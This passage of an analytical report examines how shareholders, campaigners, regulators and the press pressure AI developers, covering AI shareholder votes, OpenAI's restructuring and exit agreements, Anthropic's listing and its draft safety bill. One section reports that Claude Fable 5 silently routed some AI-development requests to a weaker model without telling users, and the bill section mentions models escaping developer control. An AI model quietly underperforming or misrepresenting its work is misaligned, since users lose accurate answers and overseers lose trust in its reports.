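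In *Governance under the Gun*, Gantchev, Gredil and Jotikasthira (2017) studied companies that hedge funds had not yet targeted, in industries where the funds had targeted others. Companies in one industry often change together for other reasons, such as a fall in demand, so the researchers measured the threat to an industry by how much new money flowed into the activist hedge funds that invested in it. They then compared companies whose directors had probably heard about activism first-hand with those whose directors had not. They counted a director as informed if he or she had attended the same university programme, at about the same time, as a director of a company that activists had targeted in another industry.

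When the threat was high, the companies with informed directors took on more debt, paid out more, held less cash and cut capital spending relative to the others. Their return on assets improved, and those that made such changes became less likely to be targeted. Under a strong threat, the value of companies with informed directors rose by about 6% more over three years than that of companies with less informed directors. An average target gained about 16%. Aslan and Kumar found that targets' rivals lost value as the targets became stronger competitors, but Gantchev and colleagues could not replicate that result. The two groups disagree about whether activism benefits shareholders across an industry, but both found that untargeted companies changed their policies.

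Directors have personal reasons to take a shareholder campaign seriously. In *Consequences to Directors of Shareholder Activism*, Gow, Shin and Srinivasan (2014) examined 1,490 campaigns from 2004 to 2012. Over roughly two years, 21.4% of directors left the board at companies that faced a proxy contest, compared with 12.5% at companies no activist had targeted. The figure was 20.7% where the activist asked for board seats without starting a contest, and 15.7% even where the activist made no public demand about the board.

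Activists may choose companies whose directors were about to leave anyway. Gow and colleagues therefore compared directors whom activists had singled out with other directors of the same company, and the results still suggested that activism caused departures. They could not tell whether the directors gave in to a demand or left because the campaign had made the job unpleasant. They found no sign that directors of targeted companies lost seats on other companies' boards, although an earlier study of proxy contests had found such losses. The departures from targeted boards complicate the evidence on what pressure achieves when the same people stay in charge, because some of the change that follows a campaign may come from new directors.

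An investor may not need to start a campaign to influence a company. *Potential Activism and the Threat of Public Campaigns* (Payne-Mann, Stice-Lawrence and Wong, 2025) examines shareholders who owned more than 5% of a company and had declared no wish to control it, but who had run a public campaign at another company in the previous three years. After these shareholders invested, share returns and chief executive turnover were higher than after purely passive investments but lower than after open campaigns. They also voted with management more often than other investors who had declared no wish for control, which suggests that they settled disagreements in private. In 2025 the SEC made such threats more burdensome by requiring investors with more than 5% to file the longer disclosure form that activists use if they pressure managers by threatening to withhold votes from directors.

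These studies measure payouts, investment, share returns and jobs, not safety. They show that managers respond to investors who might remove them, but a company that cuts capital spending to please a hedge fund could just as easily cut safety testing.

That concern has some support in evidence on social performance, meaning how a company treats its workers, communities and the environment. DesJardine and Durand (2020), in *Disentangling the Effects of Hedge Fund Activism on Firm Financial and Social Performance*, found that companies briefly gained market value and profitability after hedge funds targeted them, but that their investment spending and social performance later declined. Shareholders who file social proposals want social performance to improve, but ratings stayed flat in McDonnell and colleagues' study, which therefore offers no evidence that they usually succeed.

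### What shareholders have asked about AI

Arjuna Capital, an activist investment firm, filed some of the earliest shareholder proposals on AI, which concerned false information from generative AI. One at Microsoft won 21% of the vote in December 2023, according to Fortune (2024). In 2024, Arjuna and the non-profit group Open MIC asked Meta's board to report within a year on the risks that generative AI posed to the company's operations, its finances and public welfare (Open MIC, *AI Proposals Ask Tech Giants to go “Beyond Platitudes”*). Alphabet's shareholders voted on a similar proposal that year.

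Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta has since fallen, from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, by Glass Lewis's count. The average depends partly on what the proposals ask for and how many are at Amazon, where no founder holds a majority of the votes. The largest fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, have also become less willing to support climate-related measures, according to Insurance Journal (2026). This affects several AI proposals that concern the electricity data centres use.

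The environmental group As You Sow, the Presbyterian Church (USA) and two investment firms filed those proposals in 2026, asking Amazon, Meta and Alphabet how they would reconcile their data centres with their climate commitments (As You Sow, *Investor Concerns Mount As Big Tech’s AI Power Race Threatens Credibility*, 2026). Support for the request at Amazon fell from 20.1% in 2025 to 18.4% in 2026. The National Legal and Policy Center, which also files proposals against companies' climate and diversity programmes, asked Meta and Alphabet to assess the risks of improperly using outside data to develop AI. Support hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, going from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta and from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet.

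Proposals to change who oversees AI received less support. A proposal to make Alphabet's audit committee formally responsible for AI won 3.7% of the vote in 2026, and one for a worker-oriented advisory council at Amazon won almost no votes. Glass Lewis concludes that investors hesitate to overrule a board unless the shareholder filing the proposal has identified a clear problem and a sensible remedy.

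Alphabet's shareholders also voted in June 2026 on a proposal asking for a report on how gaps in oversight could let governments use its AI and cloud services for surveillance, censorship and targeting. More than 40 investors, led by Zevin Asset Management, supported it. They wanted to know whether Google could see what a government did with its tools and would step in if it found misuse. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, backed the proposal against management's advice. The board replied that its existing safeguards and disclosures were good enough. Two Jewish organisations, the Anti-Defamation League and the investment adviser JLens, opposed the proposal because they thought it singled out Israel. No proposal on the subject appears in Gibson Dunn's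 list of those that won a majority by July 1, so it did not pass.

Microsoft's shareholders have given more support to a similar request. In 2025 over 26% voted for a report on whether the company's human rights checks work, including whether customers such as armies misuse its AI and cloud services. A Catholic order, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, filed the proposal again with 55 other shareholders for the meeting of December 8, 2026. Together they own more than $300 million of Microsoft stock, compared with $80 million for the previous year's filers, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). Microsoft's board recommended voting against this and the other three shareholder proposals on the ballot, according to *Microsoft Aktie* (2026) from the German investor site AktienCheck.

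There is little sign that these votes changed what the companies do. Filers usually withdraw a proposal once a company has met it, so the repeated requests about data, energy and human rights suggest that the companies had not met them. In 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to pursue weapons and certain kinds of surveillance technology, which helped prompt the investors' proposal on military work. The votes mostly reached the attention rung of the five-rung ladder, because a board that opposes a proposal has to explain why. None of these requests addressed the testing of models for dangerous capabilities, so even complete success would have done little to improve it.

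### What the founders' votes hide

At companies with dual-class shares, the official result can make outside support look much weaker than it is. If insiders cast all their votes against a proposal, then

outside support = total support ÷ (1 − insiders' share of the votes)

If insiders hold 52% of the votes and all oppose a proposal that wins 15% overall, the proposal has won 31% of the outsiders' votes (15% out of 48%).

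At the 2026 meetings, the founders held 60.8% of the votes at Meta and 52.9% at Alphabet. The table applies the formula to the results Glass Lewis reports.

| Request in 2026 | Company | Total support | Estimated outside support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give every share one vote | Meta | 26.5% | 68% |
| Give every share one vote | Alphabet | 31.2% | 66% |
| Assess the risks of improper data use in AI | Meta | 10.2% | 26% |
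| Assess the risks of improper data use in AI | Alphabet | 12.3% | 26% |
| Reconcile data centres with climate goals | Meta | 6.9% | 18% |
| Reconcile data centres with climate goals | Alphabet | 7.4% | 16% |
| Make the audit committee responsible for AI | Alphabet | 3.7% | 8% |

These estimates assume that everyone voted. If the founders cast all their votes but outsiders cast only four-fifths of theirs, outside support for the data proposal at Meta would be 30% instead of 26%. If some insiders voted in favour, outside support would be lower.

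The founders' votes defeated the proposals for equal voting rights, which about two-thirds of outside votes supported. The AI proposals would have failed even without the founders, because most outside votes also opposed them. Counting only outside votes also explains why the climate request seemed so much more popular at Amazon. It received 18.4% there, close to the estimated 18% of outside votes at Meta and 16% at Alphabet.

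Outside shareholders sometimes support proposals on social issues in large numbers. At Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments, 56% of investors other than insiders voted for a study of the company's effect on human rights, according to one of the religious groups behind the Microsoft proposal. That group also filed the Palantir proposal, so it had an interest in publicising the outside vote rather than the total.

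If the founders opposed a shareholder proposal, it could win at most 39.2% of the vote at Meta and 47.1% at Alphabet, even with every other shareholder in favor. Institutions' rule of voting against directors who ignore a majority would not apply, and the founders could re-elect those directors anyway. At SpaceX, where Musk holds more than 82% of the votes, a proposal he opposed would get less than 18%. At such companies, other investors can use a proposal mainly to show managers and the public what they think.

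### Caution or returns

Many investors want AI companies to earn more from their spending, and some want them to take more care. SOC Investment Group has reasons to want both. It owns less than 1% of Amazon and of Alphabet, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Walmart shareholder pushes firms to report impact of Trump's immigration policies* (2025). SOC's *Artificial Intelligence* mentions the danger of mass job losses and surveillance, and notes that the developers themselves acknowledge risks to society that may be existential.

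Yet SOC's AI proposals for the 2027 meetings of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle focus on financial questions. SOC wants the companies to report how much revenue their AI products generate and how much revenue they need for a competitive return on their investment. It complains that none has disclosed either figure, despite spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. The choice may be tactical, since investors who reject social proposals might still want these numbers.

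Even investors who press for safeguards often do so on financial grounds. Storebrand, a Norwegian asset manager that supported the Alphabet proposal on government use, told Nolan that failures over human rights could cause legal and reputational damage that reduces the company's long-term value. Another supporter, Azzad Asset Management, warned that Alphabet would struggle to recruit talented people. These arguments give managers a financial reason to act, but only where misuse is likely to cost the company money.

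Disclosing AI returns could improve or weaken safety. If the figures disappointed investors, they might demand less spending on data centres, which could slow the development of more capable models. Managers might instead release products sooner to improve the figures. In the earlier example, a launch delay cost the company $500 million. If investors began to judge managers by each year's AI revenue, managers would have more to lose from the same delay, and campaigners would find it harder to secure.

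## Challengers without votes, and what they use instead

Most people who press AI developers over safety have no formal vote. Campaign groups, academics, former employees and parents of young users usually own no shares, and some of the developers' largest investors hold non-voting shares. The table compares these challengers with voting shareholders at a listed American company.

| | Shareholder with a vote | Challenger without a vote |
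|---|---|---|
| Right to be heard | Can put a request on the ballot if it meets the SEC's conditions | None |
| Right to information | Receives annual reports and can demand certain board records | Sees what the company publishes, insiders disclose or courts release |
| Company's duty to reply | Must print a valid proposal or give a reason for excluding it | None |
| Public count of support | The company publishes the result of each vote | Signatures and opinion polls |
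| Sanction | Can vote against directors or run candidates against them | None, except through other people |
| Fixed date | The annual meeting | None, unless a court or official sets one |

The first obstacle for outside challengers is often that the company has no duty to reply to them. In 2024 The Midas Project, a new nonprofit that campaigns for AI companies to adopt stricter safety rules, chose Cognition as its first major target. Cognition sells Devin, a software agent that writes and runs code on its own, and the group could find no policy on how the company tested Devin for risks. Cognition did not answer the group's emails, so the group started a petition.

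Shareholders have a limited right to information. At a company incorporated in Delaware, a shareholder with a proper purpose can demand board minutes and similar records, and can sue if the company refuses. The minutes might show whether directors discussed a model's risks, but they are unlikely to contain its test results.

A vote measures support better than a petition does. When 26% of the votes at Microsoft went to a proposal on human rights checks, managers also knew that most of the votes were against it. A petition with 10,000 signatures doesn't show how many people read it and declined to sign.

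A defeated shareholder can try again at the next annual meeting, but campaigners have to revive public interest themselves. Few of the boycotts in King's study stayed in the news, so managers who wait have a good chance of outlasting a campaign.

Where a founder controls the votes, shareholders can still speak and have their votes counted at a regular meeting, but they lose most of their power to penalize the company's leaders. Meta for years resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on the same subject, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Zuckerberg could outvote the shareholders, but the company still had to settle.

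### Advantages of having no vote

To file a proposal under Rule 14a-8, a shareholder must have held $2,000 of the company's voting shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. Each filer may submit one proposal per meeting, of at most 500 words, and usually must submit it months in advance. The company can try to exclude the proposal on the grounds that it concerns ordinary business.

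Opponents of Anthropic's listing could choose when to protest and what to demand, but they had no means of stopping the sale, which went ahead. In the week of the listing, they called it a "reckless attempt to amass power" in an open letter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. On the first day of trading, protesters gathered at the company's headquarters and near the Nasdaq in New York. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September, called for a ban on self-improving AI systems.

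Campaigners can also speak directly for those affected, and can object to a harm even if it is profitable and likely to stay so. Investors usually have to argue that a harm will eventually cost the company money, as supporters of the proposal on government use of Alphabet's AI did.

Campaigners don't have to prove that they own anything, so outsiders may wonder whom they represent. When The Midas Project announced its campaign against Cognition, one reader complained that the group's website did not say who ran or supported it, and that it might be a competitor. The founder replied that he had signed the announcement and that nonprofits must disclose their finances. Competitors do sometimes join such campaigns, as Meta did in December 2024 when it urged California's attorney general to stop OpenAI's restructuring.

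### Persuading people who have power

Challengers without votes mainly try to persuade someone who has authority over the company or controls a resource it needs. The Midas Project's founder had seen this work in animal welfare campaigns. Catering companies sell to hospitals and universities, not directly to the public, but a university worried about its students' opinion can move a contract worth millions of dollars to another caterer. He also cited 586 animal welfare commitments from food manufacturers, some of which sell only to other businesses, but acknowledged that it was uncertain how far companies would keep their promises on cage-free eggs.

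One reader discussing the Cognition campaign doubted that its approach would transfer unchanged to AI. The reader argued that AI companies probably worry less about public image than food companies do, and more about losing employees or facing new regulation, so campaigners should concentrate on staff, officials and investors.

In the manager's calculation, a powerful ally raises D, the damage the company can expect if it refuses. But allies will press only demands that serve their own aims and fall within their legal authority, so campaigners may win some requests and see others dropped.

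### OpenAI's restructuring, 2024–2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a company to raise money from investors. The nonprofit controlled the company, and investors' returns were capped, with a limit of 100 times their investment for the first investors. Any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

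On December 27, 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The corporation would run the business. The nonprofit would give up control in exchange for shares and fund charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said that it needed more capital than it had expected and that investors wanted conventional stock.

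Some investors had attached conditions to their money. Those in an October 2024 funding round could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

The critics looked for someone who could block OpenAI's restructuring and found two candidates, both state attorneys general. A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and the state attorney general enforces that duty on the public's behalf, since ordinary citizens generally cannot sue. OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, and Rob Bonta, California's, both had authority over it. Both were examining the plan by early 2025.

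A coalition of California charities and community groups petitioned Bonta to protect the nonprofit's assets and place them under independent control. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees sought to support Elon Musk's lawsuit against the restructuring, arguing that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission. Later that month, Not For Private Gain published an open letter to Bonta and Jennings, asking them to keep the nonprofit in charge. Its signatories included former employees, legal scholars and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton.

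On May 5, less than two weeks after the letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general. The company would still become a public benefit corporation and remove the caps on investors' profits.

The critics continued to contest the terms. On June 18 The Midas Project and another campaign group, the Tech Oversight Project, released the OpenAI Files, a collection of material from more than 200 sources, including former employees. The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) summarises the groups' allegations that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements and threats to employees' shares to silence criticism, broken safety commitments, and put product launches ahead of responsible development.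 The groups also alleged that directors overseeing the restructuring had significant potential conflicts of interest.

OpenAI had promised six weeks earlier that the nonprofit would keep control, but the Tech Oversight Project still warned that the restructuring could move managerial control to a for-profit corporation. The groups wanted OpenAI to keep the profit caps, put its mission first and accept oversight strong enough to enforce its past commitments. Tyler Johnston, who directs The Midas Project, argued that the nonprofit had a legal duty to humanity, and therefore to everyone who read the report, a claim on which no shareholder proposal could have been based.

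In September Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI about the deaths of people who had used ChatGPT, including a California teenager who killed himself. They said the company's safeguards had not worked and linked the issue to their review of the restructuring. OpenAI also needed consent from Microsoft, its largest outside investor, and negotiated with it separately. The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to oppose it.

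### What the critics won

Each group of critics had its own list, and the table combines their main requests.

| Request | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Keep the nonprofit in control | Granted on paper: the OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors |
| Put the mission ahead of profit | Partly granted: directors may consider only the mission on safety and security, but must balance it with shareholders' interests on other matters |
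| Keep the profit caps | Refused: investors hold ordinary shares with no limit on their returns |
| Separate the nonprofit's leaders from the company's | Mostly refused: at least two Foundation directors must stay off the company's board, but the rest may serve on both |
| Give the charity full value for its assets | Disputed: it received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the company's value grows more than tenfold over 15 years |
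| Provide outside oversight | Partly granted: the attorneys general receive notice of major changes and can enforce the agreements, but the public cannot |

The critics did best on control and safety, which fall within an attorney general's duty to protect a charity's purpose. They lost on profit caps, which investors most wanted to remove. One possible explanation is that the managers weighed what they would lose by conceding each point. They gave up little by leaving the nonprofit in control, because most of the same people could sit on both boards. If they had kept the caps, OpenAI might have lost the investment that the restructuring was meant to secure.

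The concessions reached written policy, the third of the ladder's five rungs. The Foundation's safety committee largely determines whether they also change daily practice.

### Who caused the reversal

OpenAI's memoranda with the attorneys general show that these officials influenced the final terms. Their influence on the reversal in May is less certain, because the main evidence is the company's own announcement. But OpenAI had a financial reason to avoid a fight with them. If a state lawsuit had delayed the restructuring beyond December 2025, OpenAI could have lost up to $20 billion of the SoftBank investment. If keeping the nonprofit in control cut the chance of such a delay by, for example, 30 percentage points, the concession preserved up to $6 billion in expected investment.

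The critics' contribution is harder to establish. Both attorneys general were examining the plan before the April open letter, so the letter did not start their reviews. It may have given them legal arguments, or shown that they would have public support if they resisted a powerful company based in California. The reversal came less than two weeks after the letter, but a board would probably have needed longer than that to settle a new structure with two states. The OpenAI Files were published after the reversal, so they could have influenced only the detailed terms.

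Musk's campaign is a serious competing explanation for OpenAI's decision to keep its nonprofit in control. He co-founded OpenAI, later left and set up xAI, a competitor. He sued in 2024, claiming OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. In February 2025 he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI's board rejected the offer, but it set a public price that any plan for the nonprofit to give up control would have to beat. In March a federal judge refused to block the restructuring while the case continued but offered an early trial. By keeping the nonprofit in control, OpenAI weakened one of Musk's main arguments and no longer had to say what that control was worth.

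OpenAI's reversal satisfied the attorneys general but not Musk, whose lawsuit was still pending when the restructuring closed. This makes it more likely that the attorneys general's approval was the decisive condition, and that the lawsuit and the letters added to the risk of refusing.

No other leading developer is a good comparison, because none was a charity trying to change its form. This also limits what campaigners elsewhere can learn from the case. Bonta and Jennings had this authority because OpenAI's founders created it as a nonprofit in 2015. No charity controls Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX or Anthropic, so their critics would need officials with other powers.

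### Investors with money but no votes

After Anthropic's listing, Amazon held 1.92 billion non-voting shares and Alphabet 1.79 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). At the offer price, these stakes were worth about $159 billion and $149 billion. They were nearly 11% and 10% of the company, counting shares that Anthropic may have to issue later.

Neither company can use these shares to file a proposal, because Rule 14a-8 requires the filer to hold shares that can vote on it. Selling them would not give outsiders much more influence either. Class N shares become voting Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them, as Lichtenberg notes, but the public would still hold 49.9% of the vote, divided among more people.

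Their main leverage comes from what Anthropic needs. It has committed to spend nearly $900 billion on computing with partners that include Amazon and Google, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). A partner that delayed new capacity could slow the training of a model. Some of Amazon's investment may also depend on Anthropic's progress. *Anthropic's S-1*, published by Augment, a marketplace for shares in private companies, puts Amazon's total commitment at up to $33 billion, including sums that it pays only when Anthropic reaches certain milestones. Augment does not describe the milestones, but if one were a safety test, Amazon would have a strong way to insist on it.

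If they used this leverage, both partners would lose computing sales and reduce the value of their own stakes. Google also sells competing models, so a demand from Google that Anthropic delay a release could look like an attempt to hold back a competitor, whatever the reason. The easiest time for Amazon and Google to set conditions is before a new investment. They had such an opportunity in November 2026, when Anthropic sold another $26 billion of shares to companies including Google and Nvidia, as Hindustan Times reports. Libnanews' *Anthropic closes its first session at $97.17* describes these as also being Class N shares, so the buyers got no ordinary votes.

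There is no well-documented case of Amazon or Google using its position to make Anthropic more careful. Either company could have made private requests that went unreported, and both have commercial reasons to want a reliable product. The clearest examples of investors using leverage on a developer come from OpenAI, where the investors had other aims. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, attributes Altman's return in 2023 partly to huge pressure from investors. Microsoft had no seat on the board that dismissed him, but it offered jobs to him and any staff who followed. In 2024 and 2025, investors used funding conditions to push for OpenAI's restructuring.

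### What a listing gives outsiders

On November 18, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 a share for its initial public offering, with trading to begin the next day. The shares closed the first day at $97.17, which valued the existing stock at about $1.27 trillion, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The offering brought in $81.3 billion, a small part of which went to existing shareholders.

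OpenAI announced on June 8 that it had filed confidentially for an IPO, but it remains private (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever*, 2026). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, has since said he expects it to be ready in 2027 (TechCentral.ie, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). The company is also raising about $30 billion privately, partly in case the listing slips.

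A stock market listing gives more information even to people who own no shares. Outsiders learned from Anthropic's filings that it made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 and that some of its computing suppliers depend on borrowed money. A listed company must keep publishing such accounts, and investors can sue if it misleads them. But these rules serve investors, so they require a company to publish its safety test results only if those results matter to a reasonable investor.

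A campaigner can also buy shares and become a voter. At the first day's closing price, 21 Anthropic shares would meet the $2,000 threshold for a proposal, but holding periods apply. Someone who bought $25,000 of shares in the offering would have to wait until November 2027 to file, and the SEC may have abolished the rule by then. The founders' 50.1% also covers shareholder proposals, The Standard reports, so the other shareholders could not normally pass one even if they all voted for it.

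Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes before the company prepared to list, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The article's sources said that new supervoting shares would help insulate the leaders from outside shareholder pressure. The Straits Times quotes a warning in the filing that Anthropic's structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests". Because of that warning, investors will have trouble arguing later that they didn't know safety measures could reduce profits.

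Anthropic's listing makes it much easier for shareholders to sue its directors for breaching their duty, under Delaware's public benefit corporation law, to balance profit against other interests. At an unlisted company, the shareholders suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. At a listed company, they need only 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. At the first day's closing price, 2% of Anthropic would have cost about $25 billion, and $2 million would have bought about 20,600 shares. Winning remains difficult because courts generally accept the balance directors choose if they are informed and have no personal interest in the decision. Affected parties who own no shares still cannot bring such a case.

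Anthropic's listing does not give the public a decisive say over who governs the company. Because the trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from some of its rules, including the requirement for an independent nominating committee. The Standard reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, on the nominating committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Public shareholders did not choose this committee and cannot replace its members against the wishes of the founders and the trust.

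The founders could lose their majority. According to Lichtenberg, their special share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it. Ordinary votes would then count for much more in choosing the directors whom the trust does not appoint. But the board would also move to three-year terms, with only about a third of its seats up for election each year.

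## Press exposure and public criticism

Publishing an embarrassing fact is often the easiest way for people without a vote in a company to put pressure on it. King's research on boycotts suggests that sustained coverage hurts companies more than lost sales do. In May 2024, June 2026 and October 2026, AI developers made some concessions within a week of being criticised. They quickly conceded things that mattered little to them, but held out longer over anything that would restrict what they could build or sell.

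### From publication to decision

Public criticism may start when an insider gives documents to a reporter or an outsider notices something in a report the company published. Reporters normally ask for comment before they publish, so the press office has to find out whether the story is true and who is responsible. The legal department is responsible for a contract, the product team for a model's safeguards, and the lobbyists for the company's position on a draft law. The responsible team can defend the practice, change part of it or drop it. If the team lacks the authority to choose, or if critics blame the chief executive by name, someone more senior decides.

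Managers also have to guess what else will come out, because a denial is dangerous if the reporter has more documents. How long a decision takes depends partly on how many people have to agree to it. One team can add a warning to a product in a day, but changing hundreds of contracts takes longer because lawyers have to approve it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements, May 2024

On May 17, 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign. He expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

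Altman replied on X the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in the documents, and that he had not known about it. On May 22 Piper published company documents that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity, some of them with Altman's signature. The next day OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless that promise bound both sides.

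The critics got nearly everything they wanted within six days. The concession reached daily practice, the fourth rung of the ladder, because it changed what former employees could say without fear of losing money. Altman wrote that the company had already spent about a month fixing its exit paperwork. That may be true of the forms for future departures, but OpenAI released former employees from their exit terms only after the second article.

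The concession cost OpenAI almost no money, since by its own account it had never taken back any equity, but it may have exposed the company to more criticism. Former employees signed the April 2025 letter against the company's restructuring, and others contributed to the OpenAI Files. Some would have spoken out anyway, but the old terms gave them a strong reason to keep quiet.

### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

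Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a 319-page system card. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that readers found in the card that Anthropic would send some requests for help with advanced AI development to a weaker model without telling the user. A researcher might therefore have mistaken the weaker model's poor answer for the best Fable 5 could do.

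The next day Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the switch visible. Users would see when a request went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, and software developers who connect their programs to the model would get a reason for any refusal.

Anthropic continued to downgrade requests. Its terms of service forbid customers from using its models to build competing AI systems, and it said it did not want to help foreign adversaries catch up with the United States. Some critics had objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued that the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI research while everyone else kept access.

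The notice changed the product, but only by adding disclosure for users. It may have weakened the safeguard slightly, because people trying to get around the restriction can now see which requests trigger it. Press criticism doesn't always push a company towards more caution, and some of the critics here wanted fewer restrictions.

Critics learned of the practice only because Anthropic had described it in the system card. A company that published less would have avoided the embarrassment, at least until users discovered the practice.

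### Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework for regulating advanced AI, in which it said that states should keep full authority to legislate unless Congress passed a strong federal law. It then turned the framework into a draft bill and shared it privately with a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on Friday, October 16. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the bill and called its policies "sensible", according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

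The argument was mainly about who could stop a dangerous model. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could try, by petitioning a federal court in Washington. It would have to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court would not defer to the department's judgement and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer. Any order would expire after 45 days unless the department proved its case again.

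The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Another clause listed the power to suspend a model among those that states would lose. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, points out that this clause was not connected to the part of the bill that overrides state law, so states would have kept the power under the text as written. He thinks the drafters meant to take it away.

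Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July. The FRONTIER Act would require standards for the evaluators who check AI companies, while Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who warned that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the draft would probably make it harder for a court to block a frontier model than it is under existing law.

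Some of the reaction was favorable. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to US Congress*, Bullock also called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done. Hashim thought its provisions on company security were better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic had reason to fear a government with wide discretion. The Trump administration had barred it from Pentagon contracts, and in June export restrictions had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Wiblin understands this fear but thinks it is a reason to leave power with the states. Failing that, he suggests letting state attorneys general petition the court as well, so that public safety would not depend on one cabinet secretary.

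By Monday, October 19, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, had published a long reply, much of which thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces. Cimino promised to revise the preemption language so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He defended a demanding legal test for blocking models as a guard against abuse, but said it could not be so demanding that nobody ever used the power. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He also pointed out that the draft would let a court halt a company's internal use of a model, which thezvi considers a big improvement on earlier proposals.

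The promise on preemption was narrower than what critics demanded. Wiblin notes that it would not let states halt the training or release of a model. He reports that Amodei conceded the company could have handled the bill better but blamed poor communication. Wiblin thinks the disagreement was about substance.

On November 30, just over six weeks after the leak, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay with five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises his position. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could impose stricter rules in many areas. Government bodies or evaluators they authorised would test models. Officials could also block the training or use of a model whose safeguards fell short of the standard for its capabilities. They seem not to need proof that a catastrophe is imminent to do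 so.

These principles meet more of the critics' demands than Cimino's reply did, but they are not a bill, and no revised text appears to have been made public. On November 5, the law firm Baker Botts still described the October terms in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The concession is at most a change in written policy. It concerns what Anthropic wants the law to say, so it would change practice at other developers only if Congress acted.

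Cimino's reply is good evidence that criticism caused the promise on preemption, because he made the promise while answering the critics. The cause of the November principles is less clear. Amodei had already called for a slower pace of development in September, before the leak. The Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections and will take control in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A company that expected stricter legislation would have had reason to change its position even if nobody had leaked the draft.

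### A pledge that Anthropic did not restore

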